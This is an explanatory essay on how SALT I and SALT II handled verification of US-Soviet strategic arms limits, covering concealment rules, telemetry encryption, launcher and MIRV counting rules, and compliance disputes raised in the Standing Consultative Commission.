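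The last sentence of paragraph 3 permits some practices that hide treaty-limited weapons. For example, a government that had always built its submarines in a covered hall could go on doing so. Without this exception, each side would have had to take the roofs off its shipyards, or at least defend them as innocent. Negotiators adapted the limits to such roofs in Article VI of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), signed in June 1979, which limited bombers as well. Under that article, a new bomber counts once it leaves its final assembly plant, and a new submarine's missile launchers count once the submarine begins sea trials. Weapons therefore did not count until they were out in the open, where a satellite might see them.

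The exception covers only "current" practices, so a new roof over a previously open yard would be suspicious. The two sides did not exchange lists of their practices in 1972, so a government would have needed its own old photographs of a site to show that a cover was new, and might have had to reveal them.

The exception also covers only construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. It does not mention keeping a finished submarine in port. On May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, in a statement recorded with the *Interim Agreement* under the heading "Covered Facilities", the US delegation emphasized the importance of Article V and in particular its "application to fitting out or berthing submarines". Fitting out is the work that remains after the hull has left the building hall, and berthing is tying up a submarine in port.

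The Americans cared about these places because of how the submarine limits worked. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on submarines, but each one beyond 740 on nuclear-powered submarines had to replace an older launcher, on land or at sea. The Soviets had to start dismantling the old launchers by the time the replacement submarine began sea trials. American analysts therefore needed to see each new submarine and count its missile tubes before it went to sea, where they might lose track of it. If the Soviets had covered the fitting-out basins and berths, the analysts would have lost their best chance to count the tubes. The Soviets might also have defended a covered basin as a construction practice, and the statement looks like an attempt to rule out that defense.

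The American statement on submarines did not bind the Soviet Union, however. The documents attached to the Interim Agreement fall into three groups: agreed statements, common understandings and unilateral statements. The heads of both delegations initialed the agreed statements. For a common understanding, one side made a statement and the other confirmed it. For example, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, accepted the American view that modernization could enlarge a silo by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The submarine statement was unilateral, and the record contains no Soviet reply to it. The United States had warned Moscow that it would object to new covers, but the Soviets could still say that they had never agreed.

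### The tighter text of 1979

Article XV of SALT II repeats the three paragraphs of 1972. The agreed statements and common understandings attached to it are new, and they all concern the paragraph on concealment.

A 1979 agreed statement defines deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede" verification by national technical means. The definition is nearly circular, but it does establish that the government must have intended to obstruct verification. In the 1972 text, "deliberate" describes the concealment, so a government might have been in breach for covering something on purpose, whatever its reason. The 1979 definition made an accusation harder to prove, because the accuser had to judge the other side's motives from photographs.

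In a common understanding, the negotiators added that neither side would use shelters over ICBM silo launchers if the shelters impeded verification. The rule omits the word "deliberate", so motive doesn't matter. A roof meant only to keep snow out of an open silo is forbidden if it also keeps a satellite from seeing the silo. The rule applies "in addition to" the obligations in paragraph 3, so the exception for current practices, which qualifies only the obligation in that paragraph, probably does not excuse a shelter either. This is the easiest of the concealment provisions to apply because it applies to a specific object that a satellite can see.

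Another common understanding extends the ban on deliberate concealment to all of the treaty's provisions, including those on testing. The 1972 wording did not mention testing, though it could reasonably be read to cover the tests that the ABM Treaty already restricted. The 1979 text also specifically forbids "concealing the association between ICBMs and launchers during testing". The treaty classified launchers partly by the missiles that each side had developed and tested for them, so hiding which missile belonged to which launcher could have put a launcher in the wrong class. Each side could still test penetration aids, which are decoys and similar devices that help a warhead get past missile defenses, although they can also confuse an observer.

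The most complicated addition concerns telemetry from missile tests. In October 1969, according to The Space Review, an NRO officer reported that the group studying verification needed a new definition for a ban on suppressing telemetry. The 1972 agreements contained no such ban. In 1979 the two sides agreed that each could encrypt its telemetry, but that neither would engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information" when the denial impeded verification of the treaty.

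The rule also covers ways of withholding data without encrypting it, and SIPRI gives two examples. Engineers could record the data on a tape inside the missile and recover it after the flight, or they could send it on a weak, narrow radio beam that only their own ground stations could pick up. Either method would be a breach if it prevented the other side from checking compliance with a treaty limit.

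The rule also does not ban all encryption, and this caused the trouble. SALT II limited throw-weight, which is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the devices that release them and its penetration aids. For example, each side could introduce one new type of light ICBM, but after at most 25 test launches it could no longer change that missile's throw-weight by more than five percent. A photograph cannot show a difference that small, but telemetry might. As SIPRI points out, the same data help an analyst estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit and which any military would want to keep secret. A Soviet engineer who encrypted the data to hide the missile's accuracy would also have denied the Americans evidence of its throw-weight.

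Each government had to decide for itself whether a particular piece of encryption impeded verification. A side that could not read a channel could not be sure what was on it. If it complained that it needed certain measurements, it would reveal which ones its antennas could and could not collect. SIPRI calls the line between acceptable and unacceptable encryption poorly defined, and the two governments soon disputed it. SIPRI also notes that the rule lacked legal force because the United States never ratified SALT II.

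### Where to take a complaint

Because so much depended on interpretation, the two sides needed a place to discuss it. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty required them to set up a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). They established it on December 21, 1972, according to a narrative history that FAS publishes with the treaty, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The Interim Agreement used the same commission. Until the SCC existed, the SALT delegations or ordinary diplomats were to handle any questions.

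Under Article XIII, the commission would consider questions about compliance and situations that seemed ambiguous, and would agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. It could also discuss changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty and further limits on arms. Each side could provide information there to reassure the other, but did not have to. According to the State Department's report, one side might raise a question based on what its satellites or antennas had collected, and the other would offer information to clear it up.

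The commission was also to consider "unintended interference with national technical means of verification". When a satellite stops working, its owner often cannot tell whether somebody attacked it, a stray radio signal disrupted it or a component failed. The French reports of 1970 had described two unrelated events as an attack on an American satellite. By asking about unintended interference, a government could find out what had happened without accusing the other side of breaking the treaty. If the interference turned out to be deliberate, the commission could discuss it as a question of compliance.

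Article XIII contains no matching provision for concealment. The State Department assumed that the commission could take up such questions anyway, and SALT II made this explicit by adding "unintended impeding of verification" to the list. The shelter over a silo, for example, could impede verification without anyone intending it.

The commission met in private, which let the two governments discuss evidence that neither wanted to publish. The United States kept its satellites officially secret until 1978 and could hardly have shown their photographs in a public hearing. The people responsible for the satellites worried even about loose talk among allies. When Manlio Brosio, the secretary general of NATO, asked about the French reports, General Royal Allison of the American SALT delegation said he had no information. In a memo, the NRO approved of his answer and urged the CIA to caution everyone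 involved against open discussion, because non-interference was a key subject of the closed talks with the Soviets.

In a private meeting, an American official could ask about some construction at a named place without showing the picture. The Soviets would still learn that the United States had noticed it, and perhaps guess how, but newspapers and other governments would not. Privacy also made it easier for the suspected side to change what it was doing without admitting anything in public. But outsiders could not judge whether a complaint was justified or the answer convincing.

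The commission had no inspectors and no power to rule on a dispute. A government dissatisfied with an answer could keep asking or take the matter to a higher level. If it decided the problem threatened its supreme interests, it could withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice.

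## How did the treaties turn what satellites saw into numbers?

The SALT agreements limited launchers because launchers were the part of a missile force that satellites could count. Lowenthal (1982) writes in *The START Proposal*, a Congressional Research Service paper, that this choice partly reflected the limits of American monitoring. Analysts could see raw materials arrive at a missile factory and shifts change, but they could not tell what the factory had made until it came out. Once a missile was in its silo, only a physical inspection could reliably show how many warheads it carried.

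### What made a launcher countable

Building a missile silo takes months of digging and concrete work in the open. The silo stays in place, so an analyst can check the same spot on every new photograph. It looks like little else and has no civilian use, so an analyst who identifies one doesn't have to ask what its owner intends to do with it. There were also few enough silos to list one by one. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union had 2,452 ICBM launchers between them.

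Submarines and bombers move, but they come from a few yards and factories and return to known bases. In *SALT II*, a paper written for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, Milburn and Watman (1979) argued that satellites could constantly observe the submarine yards and count the boats as they appeared.

The number of launchers was also a reasonable measure of military strength. A missile needs a launcher, so a country with 1,000 silos could fire at most 1,000 missiles from them in a first salvo, however many more it had in storage.

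Because new weapons were slow to build, the other side had several chances to notice them. Milburn and Watman divided the life of a new weapon into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and thought the United States had a fair to excellent chance of detecting each stage after research. They calculated that even if the chance were only one in two at each stage, all four stages would escape detection only about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). As with repeated satellite surveys, the figure would be higher if the same concealment hid several stages.

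Satellites could also see a launcher being taken out of service. The detailed procedures were secret, but Lowenthal outlines them. To remove a silo from the count, workers stripped out the cables, cut the power connections, blew up the silo and filled the hole with dirt. To remove a submarine, they could destroy the whole boat, or cut out the section containing the missile tubes and weld the rest of the hull together.

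Test ranges were an exception to the rule that a launcher has only one purpose. Engineers need launchers for testing, training and space rockets, and the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, or SALT II, left these out of its totals. To stop either side from building up a reserve force under the guise of testing, it banned any increase of 15 percent or more in test and training launchers. It also named the ICBM test ranges: one in California, one in Florida, and two in the Soviet Union.

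### The freeze of 1972

The *Interim Agreement* barred each side from starting to build more fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, but allowed it to finish those already under construction when the agreement was signed. It did not state how many launchers either side could have. An analyst could still check for new construction by comparing good photographs from that summer with later ones, because a new excavation would be suspicious whatever the starting number.

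The agreement had to state numbers for submarines because it allowed new ones in exchange for older launchers. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. The United States already had 656, so it could reach its limit only by giving up 54 older launchers.

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), American negotiators had accepted the higher Soviet figure to compensate for a "geographical disadvantage", because Soviet submarines had to sail farther to come within range of their targets. But counting launch tubes did not show how far the missiles could fly. The new Soviet SS-N-8 had a longer range than American analysts had expected, so submarines carrying it didn't need to sail as far.

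The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads. It also let both sides replace old missiles with better ones in the same launchers, so either side could become much stronger while its launcher count stayed the same.

### Ceilings inside ceilings

SALT II set equal totals for the two sides. According to FAS, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on two of the ceilings, 2,400 and 1,320, at Vladivostok in November 1974. The treaty signed in 1979 kept both but lowered the first after a transition period, and it added two more. The weapons it covered included cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead.

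| Ceiling for each side | What counted toward it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 | All ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers |
| 1,320 | Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | Launchers of missiles with MIRVs |
| 820 | Launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs |

The ceilings also covered ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, but neither side had any.

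A silo for a MIRVed ICBM counted toward all four ceilings, while a bomber that carried only bombs counted toward just the first. Within these limits each side could choose its own mix. A side that had all 1,200 of its permitted MIRVed missile launchers could equip 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles, plus one more for every MIRVed launcher it gave up.

The United States wanted the ceiling of 820 on ICBMs with MIRVs. In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that the Soviet missiles of this type were the most likely to upset strategic stability, because they could threaten American Minuteman missiles in their silos. The Vladivostok agreement had set no separate limit on them. Vance admitted that the new ceiling would not prevent the Soviet Union from eventually being able to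 destroy the Minuteman force.

SALT II never came into force, but FAS notes that in 1980 each government said it would comply as long as the other did. President Ronald Reagan did not abandon the treaty's limits until 1986.

### Counting by type

Three of the four ceilings depended on knowing which missiles had MIRVs, and satellites could not show that. The negotiators solved this with counting rules, which assign a number to an object based on its type or appearance, regardless of what it carries.

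The main rule covered both missiles and launchers. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some had flown with only one warhead. If a launcher had ever contained or launched such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those used for testing and training. Lowenthal gives the American slogan for this rule as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed."

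The rule let analysts rely on flight tests, which they could observe, instead of on the contents of closed silos. Milburn and Watman explain that analysts could use radar either to count the warheads in a test or to infer their number from the movements of the "bus", the part of the missile that aims and releases them one at a time. A military would not trust a MIRVed missile it had never tested. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told the Senate in 1979 that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could consider it reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them.

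A missile could in principle rehearse the release of extra warheads without carrying them. SALT II therefore limited aiming and releasing maneuvers in a test to the number of warheads allowed for that type of missile, whether or not the missile released anything. It also set minimum warhead weights, so that neither side could test a few very light warheads on a large missile and leave room for more.

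These rules overcounted by design. The Soviet Union had tested its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 ICBMs both with MIRVs and with a single warhead, and Lowenthal counts 58 SS-18s deployed with only one warhead. All 58 still counted toward the MIRV ceilings.

The most disputed case involved two Soviet missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In September 1976, Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the two fields had 180 launchers, all of the type that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Some held the SS-19 and others held the older SS-11, which did not have MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each. The Soviets had just said that they would accept the American rule everywhere except at these two fields, and that more of the 180 launchers held missiles without MIRVs than with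 them.

The final treaty counted all 180 as MIRV launchers. If the Soviets had told the truth in 1976 and had not changed the missiles since, more than 90 of those launchers held missiles without MIRVs but still took up more than a tenth of the 820 places allowed. Exempting them would have meant taking the Soviet government's word for what was in each silo.

SALT II also tried to keep the same problem from recurring. Any launcher or submarine built or converted in the future had to have external features that showed whether it was for missiles with or without MIRVs. The treaty exempted existing construction programs.

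The negotiators banned the Soviet SS-16 ICBM because they found no workable way to tell its launchers from those of the SS-20, a medium-range missile that the treaty did not limit. The two missiles seemed to share components, and according to FAS, American analysts would have had great difficulty telling them apart if both had been in service. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to make its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device that aimed the reentry vehicle.

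Counting by type could produce strange results years later. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) also counted launchers until their owner eliminated them by agreed procedures. According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department account of those rules, empty silos for the retired American Peacekeeper missile still counted as deployed launchers, as did 96 tubes on four Trident submarines that the US Navy had converted so they could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

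### Telling one bomber from another

Bombers posed a different problem because an air force can use the same airframe for several jobs. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, which Americans called Bisons, as tankers to refuel other planes in flight. They were built like heavy bombers, and the United States had no reason to trust that they would remain tankers.

SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", which were features visible to satellites that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job, such as the absence of bomb-bay doors. Painting the word "tanker" on the fuselage would not be enough, because a repainted bomber can still carry bombs. The Soviet Union had six months after the treaty entered into force to give all of its 31 tankers of a heavy bomber type such differences. The Soviet Tupolev-142 resembled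 a heavy bomber but hunted submarines, so the treaty exempted it by name in its existing form.

The rule for cruise missiles was looser. Existing heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those without them, and the difference did not have to affect what the plane could do. A cosmetic change in the shape of a wing would have been enough. The visible difference kept the count clear as long as both sides followed the rule, but it did not prevent either side from adding cruise missiles to a bomber that lacked it. New types of bomber had to meet the stricter test.

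The two sides counted cruise missiles on planes by the same logic as warheads on missiles. Every bomber of a given type counted as carrying the most cruise missiles that any bomber of that type could carry on one mission. The two sides agreed not to equip existing types for more than 20 cruise missiles per plane, and the average across all cruise missile bombers could not exceed 28.

### How much larger is 15 percent?

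A larger silo can hold a larger missile, and a larger missile can carry more warheads. In 1972 the two sides agreed that the dimensions of a silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. They did not say whether both depth and diameter could grow by that much, or only one of them.

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is π × (diameter ÷ 2)² × depth. Because the diameter is squared, widening a silo adds more volume than deepening it by the same percentage:

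- Making the silo 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to its volume.
- Making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent, because 1.15² is about 1.32.
- Doing both adds 52 percent, because 1.15³ is about 1.52.

A Soviet engineer who increased a silo's depth and diameter by 15 percent each could argue that he had kept within the agreed figure, although the silo's volume had grown by about half. This mattered because the Soviet Union had unexpectedly managed to fit the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted.

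SALT II closed the gap by limiting volume directly. Neither side could increase a silo's original internal volume by more than 32 percent, which is almost exactly the increase from making it 15 percent wider at the same depth. If a side made a silo 10 percent wider, it could make it only about 9 percent deeper (1.32 ÷ 1.1² = 1.09). If it enlarged both dimensions by the same percentage, the limit for each was just under 10 percent.

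A limit on volume alone would still have let an engineer make room for a much fatter missile by widening a silo by 25 percent and filling in the bottom until the total increase in volume was 32 percent. The negotiators therefore also limited each dimension to the growth that would increase the volume by 32 percent if the other dimension stayed the same. That was about 15 percent for the diameter and 32 percent for the depth.

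The word "original" meant the silo's size on May 26, 1972, the day the two sides signed SALT I, or on the day it became operational if that was later. Without this fixed baseline, a government could have enlarged a silo by 32 percent, called the result the new starting point and enlarged it by another 32 percent, for a total of 74 percent.

### One silo, three warheads or seven

Launcher counts were least reliable as a measure of warheads. SALT II recorded the largest number of warheads each side had tested on each type of MIRVed missile. The number for the American Minuteman III was seven, but the United States stated that it had never deployed the missile with more than three and promised not to while the treaty lasted.

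There were 550 Minuteman IIIs. With three warheads each they carried 1,650, and with seven they would have carried 3,850. The silos would have looked the same from above in either case, and SALT II counted 550 launchers in both. Lowenthal made similar calculations for other missiles in 1982:

| Missile | Number | Warheads as reportedly deployed | Warheads at the tested maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
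| Minuteman III (US, land) | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US, submarine) | 320 | 2,880 to 3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

For the SS-18 he used a maximum of 14 warheads because the Soviets had reportedly tested its bus in a way that could release that many. The treaty set the number at ten, which would make the total 3,080.

One of the American negotiators of SALT II later complained in *Engineer Memoirs* that they had wrongly focused on launchers, when it was warheads that killed people. The Soviets, he said, were adding warheads to their missiles and making them more accurate. He was right that launchers were becoming a worse measure of strength, since an SS-17 with four warheads and an SS-18 with ten each counted as one launcher.

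SALT II partly dealt with this. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had carried in a test by May 1, 1979. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, with at most ten warheads, and submarine missiles could carry at most 14. These rules capped the number of warheads on each missile but left the total uncertain by thousands.

Limiting warheads directly would have caused its own problems. In May 1982 Reagan proposed limiting each side to 5,000 missile warheads, with no more than 2,500 on ICBMs. Lowenthal thought the only practical way to enforce this without inspection was to assume that every missile carried as many warheads as it had ever carried in a test. Each Minuteman III would then have counted as seven warheads, so the United States could have kept 357 of them and no other ICBMs. Counting the three warheads each one actually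 carried would have allowed 833. The rule would also have given the United States a reason to put seven warheads on each missile, since each would be counted as carrying seven anyway.

Lowenthal also doubted that a promise like the American one about Minuteman III would be acceptable once arsenals were smaller. A few hundred hidden warheads might make little difference when both sides have many thousands, but they could matter a great deal after deep cuts.

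### Comparing lists

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II on June 18, 1979, along with a memorandum that gave the number of weapons each had on November 1, 1978. Each also declared what it had on the day of signing.

| Category | US, Nov. 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov. 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
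| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| of which with long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,504 |

Exchanging such figures was new. In 1972 the Soviet Union had accepted a freeze on silos without stating in the agreement how many it had. Now its chief delegate, Viktor Karpov, signed a list of Soviet forces in every category, and both sides agreed to update their figures at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission.

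According to FAS, the United States neither needed nor relied on the declared numbers to check the treaty. A government that had built a secret silo would be unlikely to declare it. The declarations were meant to ensure that both sides applied the same definitions. For example, the United States had 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers that it had partly dismantled. The Soviets could have counted them and accused the Americans of exceeding the ceiling, so the treaty explicitly excluded them. The treaty also matched the two sides' names for the same weapons, such as the Soviet RS-18, which the Americans called the SS-19.

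An agreed list also made some excuses harder. If American analysts later found 1,420 silos after the Soviets had declared 1,398, the Soviets could not easily claim that the Americans had mistakenly counted old or unfinished ones.

By these figures, the treaty would have reduced both forces only slightly. The Soviet Union was 254 over the ceiling of 2,250, close to the estimate of about 250 in Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. Time gave the United States about 2,240 launchers, just under the ceiling, while the official American figures put it 33 over. The difference may come from old bombers in storage, which SALT II also counted. Both sides had room to add MIRVs, and the Soviet Union was doing so quickly. Its MIRVed launchers rose from 704 to 752 in less than eight months, and it could have added 212 more MIRVed ICBM launchers before reaching the limit of 820.

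In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged that the United States could monitor most of the treaty's counting provisions with high or high-moderate confidence, as long as the Soviets did not change their practices. It found limits on the quality of weapons much harder to monitor, and thought the United States could monitor a few provisions with only low confidence. The committee warned that these ratings described how well the United States could measure something, and that a large uncertainty might or might not matter militarily.

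### What escaped the count

Missiles in storage were the most obvious omission. SALT II did not limit how many missiles a country produced. It prohibited keeping more than one missile per launcher at a launch site, keeping more missiles in the surrounding area than normal needs required, and developing systems to reload silos rapidly. Missiles stored elsewhere did not count. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II* (1979), an article critical of the treaty, described large underground buildings from which Soviet crews could refill a silo after a test launch, and said that nobody knew how many missiles were inside.

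This worry was strongest for the SS-17 and SS-18. Both were "cold-launched", which means the missile left the silo before its engines ignited, so the silo survived and a crew could use it again. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly the Soviets could reload a silo in wartime. Spare missiles would not have added to a first strike, which depended on the number of launchers, but they might have mattered in a longer war if the silos and their crews survived.

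Mobile launchers, which carry ICBMs on vehicles, can move between satellite photographs. The United States wanted to ban them in 1972 but withdrew the proposal to get an agreement. It announced instead that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but this statement did not bind the Soviets. In 1979 a protocol to SALT II prohibited both sides from deploying mobile launchers or testing missiles from them, but only until the end of 1981. After that, they would count toward the ceilings like any other ICBM launcher unless the two sides agreed to ban them. The treaty itself banned mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs through 1985, its full term.

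Cruise missiles were small, and their most important feature, range, depended largely on how much fuel they carried. SALT II set the dividing line at 600 kilometers. If one missile flew farther than that in a test, every missile of its type counted as long-range, except those that were visibly different. The treaty counted the bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, but it had no equivalent rule for long-range cruise missiles launched from ships or from the ground. The protocol banned their deployment until the end of 1981 but allowed testing, and once it expired nothing in SALT II would limit their number.

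The Backfire, a Soviet bomber also called the Tupolev-22M, was left out of the count because the two sides could not agree on what it was for. Soviet officials called it a medium-range aircraft for use in Europe and Asia. The Americans worried that it could reach the United States, especially if it refueled in flight. Photographs could show how many Backfires there were, but not where their crews would fly them in a war.

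The issue stayed unresolved until two days before the signing, when Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement. It said that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire the ability to strike American territory, by refueling or in any other way, and would not increase its rate of production. Brezhnev confirmed that this rate would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 Backfires before SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985. That is more than the 156 heavy bombers it had declared, and none of the new Backfires would have counted as heavy bombers under the treaty.

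## Did each side keep to the rules, and could the other tell?

By September 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), and the Soviet Union had raised six about American compliance. In nearly every case the accuser had already seen the object or activity, and the two sides argued about what it was for or whether the treaty covered it.

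Much of the public record comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a secret hearing that the government declassified within weeks. The witnesses were Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner on the SCC, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal. The committee also printed a State Department account of each case. The department was defending SALT II at the time, so it had a reason to present the record favorably.

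When American analysts suspected a violation, officials from several agencies reviewed the evidence, and the president then decided whether to raise it with the Soviets. The United States brought its first compliance questions to a special session in early 1975, although some of the activity in question dated from 1973.

### Silos without missiles

In 1973 American analysts found that the Soviet Union was building additional silos of a new design at its missile fields. If the silos were for missiles, they would break the Interim Agreement's freeze on new ICBM launchers. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of SALT, put the number at about 150. The silos reportedly had doors that could be blown off and suspension equipment like a missile launcher's.

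The Soviets replied that these were hardened launch-control centers, the underground posts from which crews fire the missiles in other silos. The United States came to agree as it gathered more intelligence, and it closed the matter in early 1977, after about four years. Even the Heritage Foundation thought Moscow was unlikely to have risked installing 150 illegal missiles, though it still worried that the Soviets might convert the silos with little warning.

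### The SS-19

The Interim Agreement also barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest existing light one. The Soviets did not accept this definition.

The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973. According to the Heritage Foundation, it had a volume of about 100 cubic meters, about 45 percent more than the 69 cubic meters of the SS-11 it replaced. Yet analysts found no sign that the Soviets had enlarged the silos beyond the agreed 10 to 15 percent.

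The United States did not raise the issue until early 1975. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that analysts needed time to determine the SS-19's volume with any precision. Graybeal added that American officials had also disagreed about how to approach the Soviets. He thought the Soviets had refused a limit of about 70 cubic meters in 1972 because they already knew how large the SS-19 would be. The American negotiators had mainly wanted to keep a much bigger missile, the SS-9, out of SS-11 silos, and the limit on silo dimensions did that.

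The SCC dropped the question because the SALT II negotiators had taken it up. Graybeal feared that the United States would "buy the same horse twice" by bargaining in both places. SALT II then made the SS-19's launch weight and throw-weight the upper limits for light missiles. Senator John Glenn pointed out that the figures, 90,000 kilograms for launch weight and 3,600 kilograms for throw-weight, again came from an American statement that the Soviets had not answered. McCrory replied that the United States had given the figures only as limits for its own new missile.

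The State Department conceded that the SS-19 broke no agreed rule, but the missile did defeat the purpose for which the United States had wanted the rule. Graybeal advised against relying on unilateral statements or on the "spirit" of an agreement, which he called an American invention with little meaning to the Soviets.

### An air-defense radar at a missile range

The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974, American observers saw signs that the radar of the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, was tracking ballistic missiles descending toward a Soviet ABM test range. The Soviets might have been taking the first step toward turning the SA-5 into a missile defense, or collecting data for a new one. They might also have been using the radar to measure the flight of their own test missiles, a use the United States had exempted in its April 1972 statement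 on what "in an ABM mode" meant.

The Soviets denied testing any air-defense radar in an ABM mode and noted that the treaty did not limit radars used as range instruments. The tracking stopped shortly after the United States raised the matter. That doesn't show whether the denial was true, since the Soviets might have stopped just to end the quarrel or because they already had the data they wanted. The State Department was reassured because a real upgrade would have required many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system, and neither appeared. The two governments later recorded a shared understanding in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, which deals with the use of air-defense radars at ABM test ranges.

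### Nets, tarpaulins and weather shelters

Both sides covered things the other wanted to see. During 1974 the Soviets substantially increased their concealment of strategic weapons programs. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee record, none of it prevented verification, but American officials said they worried about where the trend might lead. By early 1975 they no longer saw the practice expanding. In early 1977 a large net appeared over a silo the Soviets were converting at a test range. The net could have hidden an increase in the silo's size. The Soviets maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity, but they removed the net.

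In a later case, the Soviets reportedly put a canvas tarpaulin over part of a huge new submarine. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, Senator Gordon Humphrey (1980) cited press reports of the covering and argued that it might hide the launch tubes for a new missile, the Typhoon.

The main Soviet complaint was about shelters over American Minuteman missile silos. Since 1962, work crews had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather. In 1973 they began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet while they modernized and hardened the silos. Between four and twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment, and the United States replied that the shelters were only for protection against the weather.

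Graybeal considered this the only real and legitimate complaint the Soviets made. The Americans knew why they had put up the shelters, but Soviet analysts could see only large roofs over silos where something was changing. In 1977 the United States reduced the shelters by almost half. The Soviets said the shelters still impeded verification, and in November 1978 added that they made it harder to tell the MIRVed Minuteman III from the Minuteman II, which had a single warhead. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, without admitting a violation. This dispute led to SALT II's ban on shelters that impede verification, whatever their purpose.

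### The one admitted breach before 1980

The Soviets missed a deadline for dismantling older launchers, which they had to do for each submarine launcher beyond 740. Procedures that the SCC worked out in 1974 gave them four months from the start of a submarine's sea trials to finish. By early 1976 they should have dismantled 51 launchers, but they had not finished 41 of them.

The Americans were preparing to complain when the Soviets admitted the delay themselves. The Soviets promised to finish by June 1, 1976, and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials before then. The State Department reported that they kept both commitments, but the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson wrote that American intelligence had found that the work was not finished until October.

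Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of, and said it broke the procedures rather than the Interim Agreement itself. In his view, the half-dismantled silos could no longer launch missiles, so the Soviets never had more working launchers than they were allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether ignoring procedures that existed to protect the treaty was not at least a technical breach of it. McCrory left that to the lawyers, but Graybeal said the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement.

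The Senate Foreign Relations Committee record also includes several smaller disputes:

| Complaint by | What it concerned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US | The Soviets reported dismantling surplus ABM test launchers by the agreed procedures, but had not fully done so | The US asked for accurate reports in future; the launchers had no military value |
| US | A new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula in October 1975, possibly an undeclared test range | The Soviets confirmed that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were their only ABM ranges |
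| USSR | The dismantling of an unfinished American ABM site in Montana | The US showed photographs from before and after |
| USSR | Articles in the American press about questions before the SCC | The US defended informing the public, and the Soviets did not formally raise it again |

Buchheim thought the commission worked partly because it was private. He said the Soviets tolerated the word "cheating" there but did not take it well in public.

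### Coded telemetry

The commission had less success with the telemetry from missile tests. SIPRI reports that the Soviets began encrypting theirs in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could intercept, and encrypted increasingly more from 1977. During the SALT II talks the CIA wanted a complete ban on encryption, but other parts of the American government wanted to keep the option for their own tests, and the United States never proposed one. The treaty prohibited encryption only when it impeded verification.

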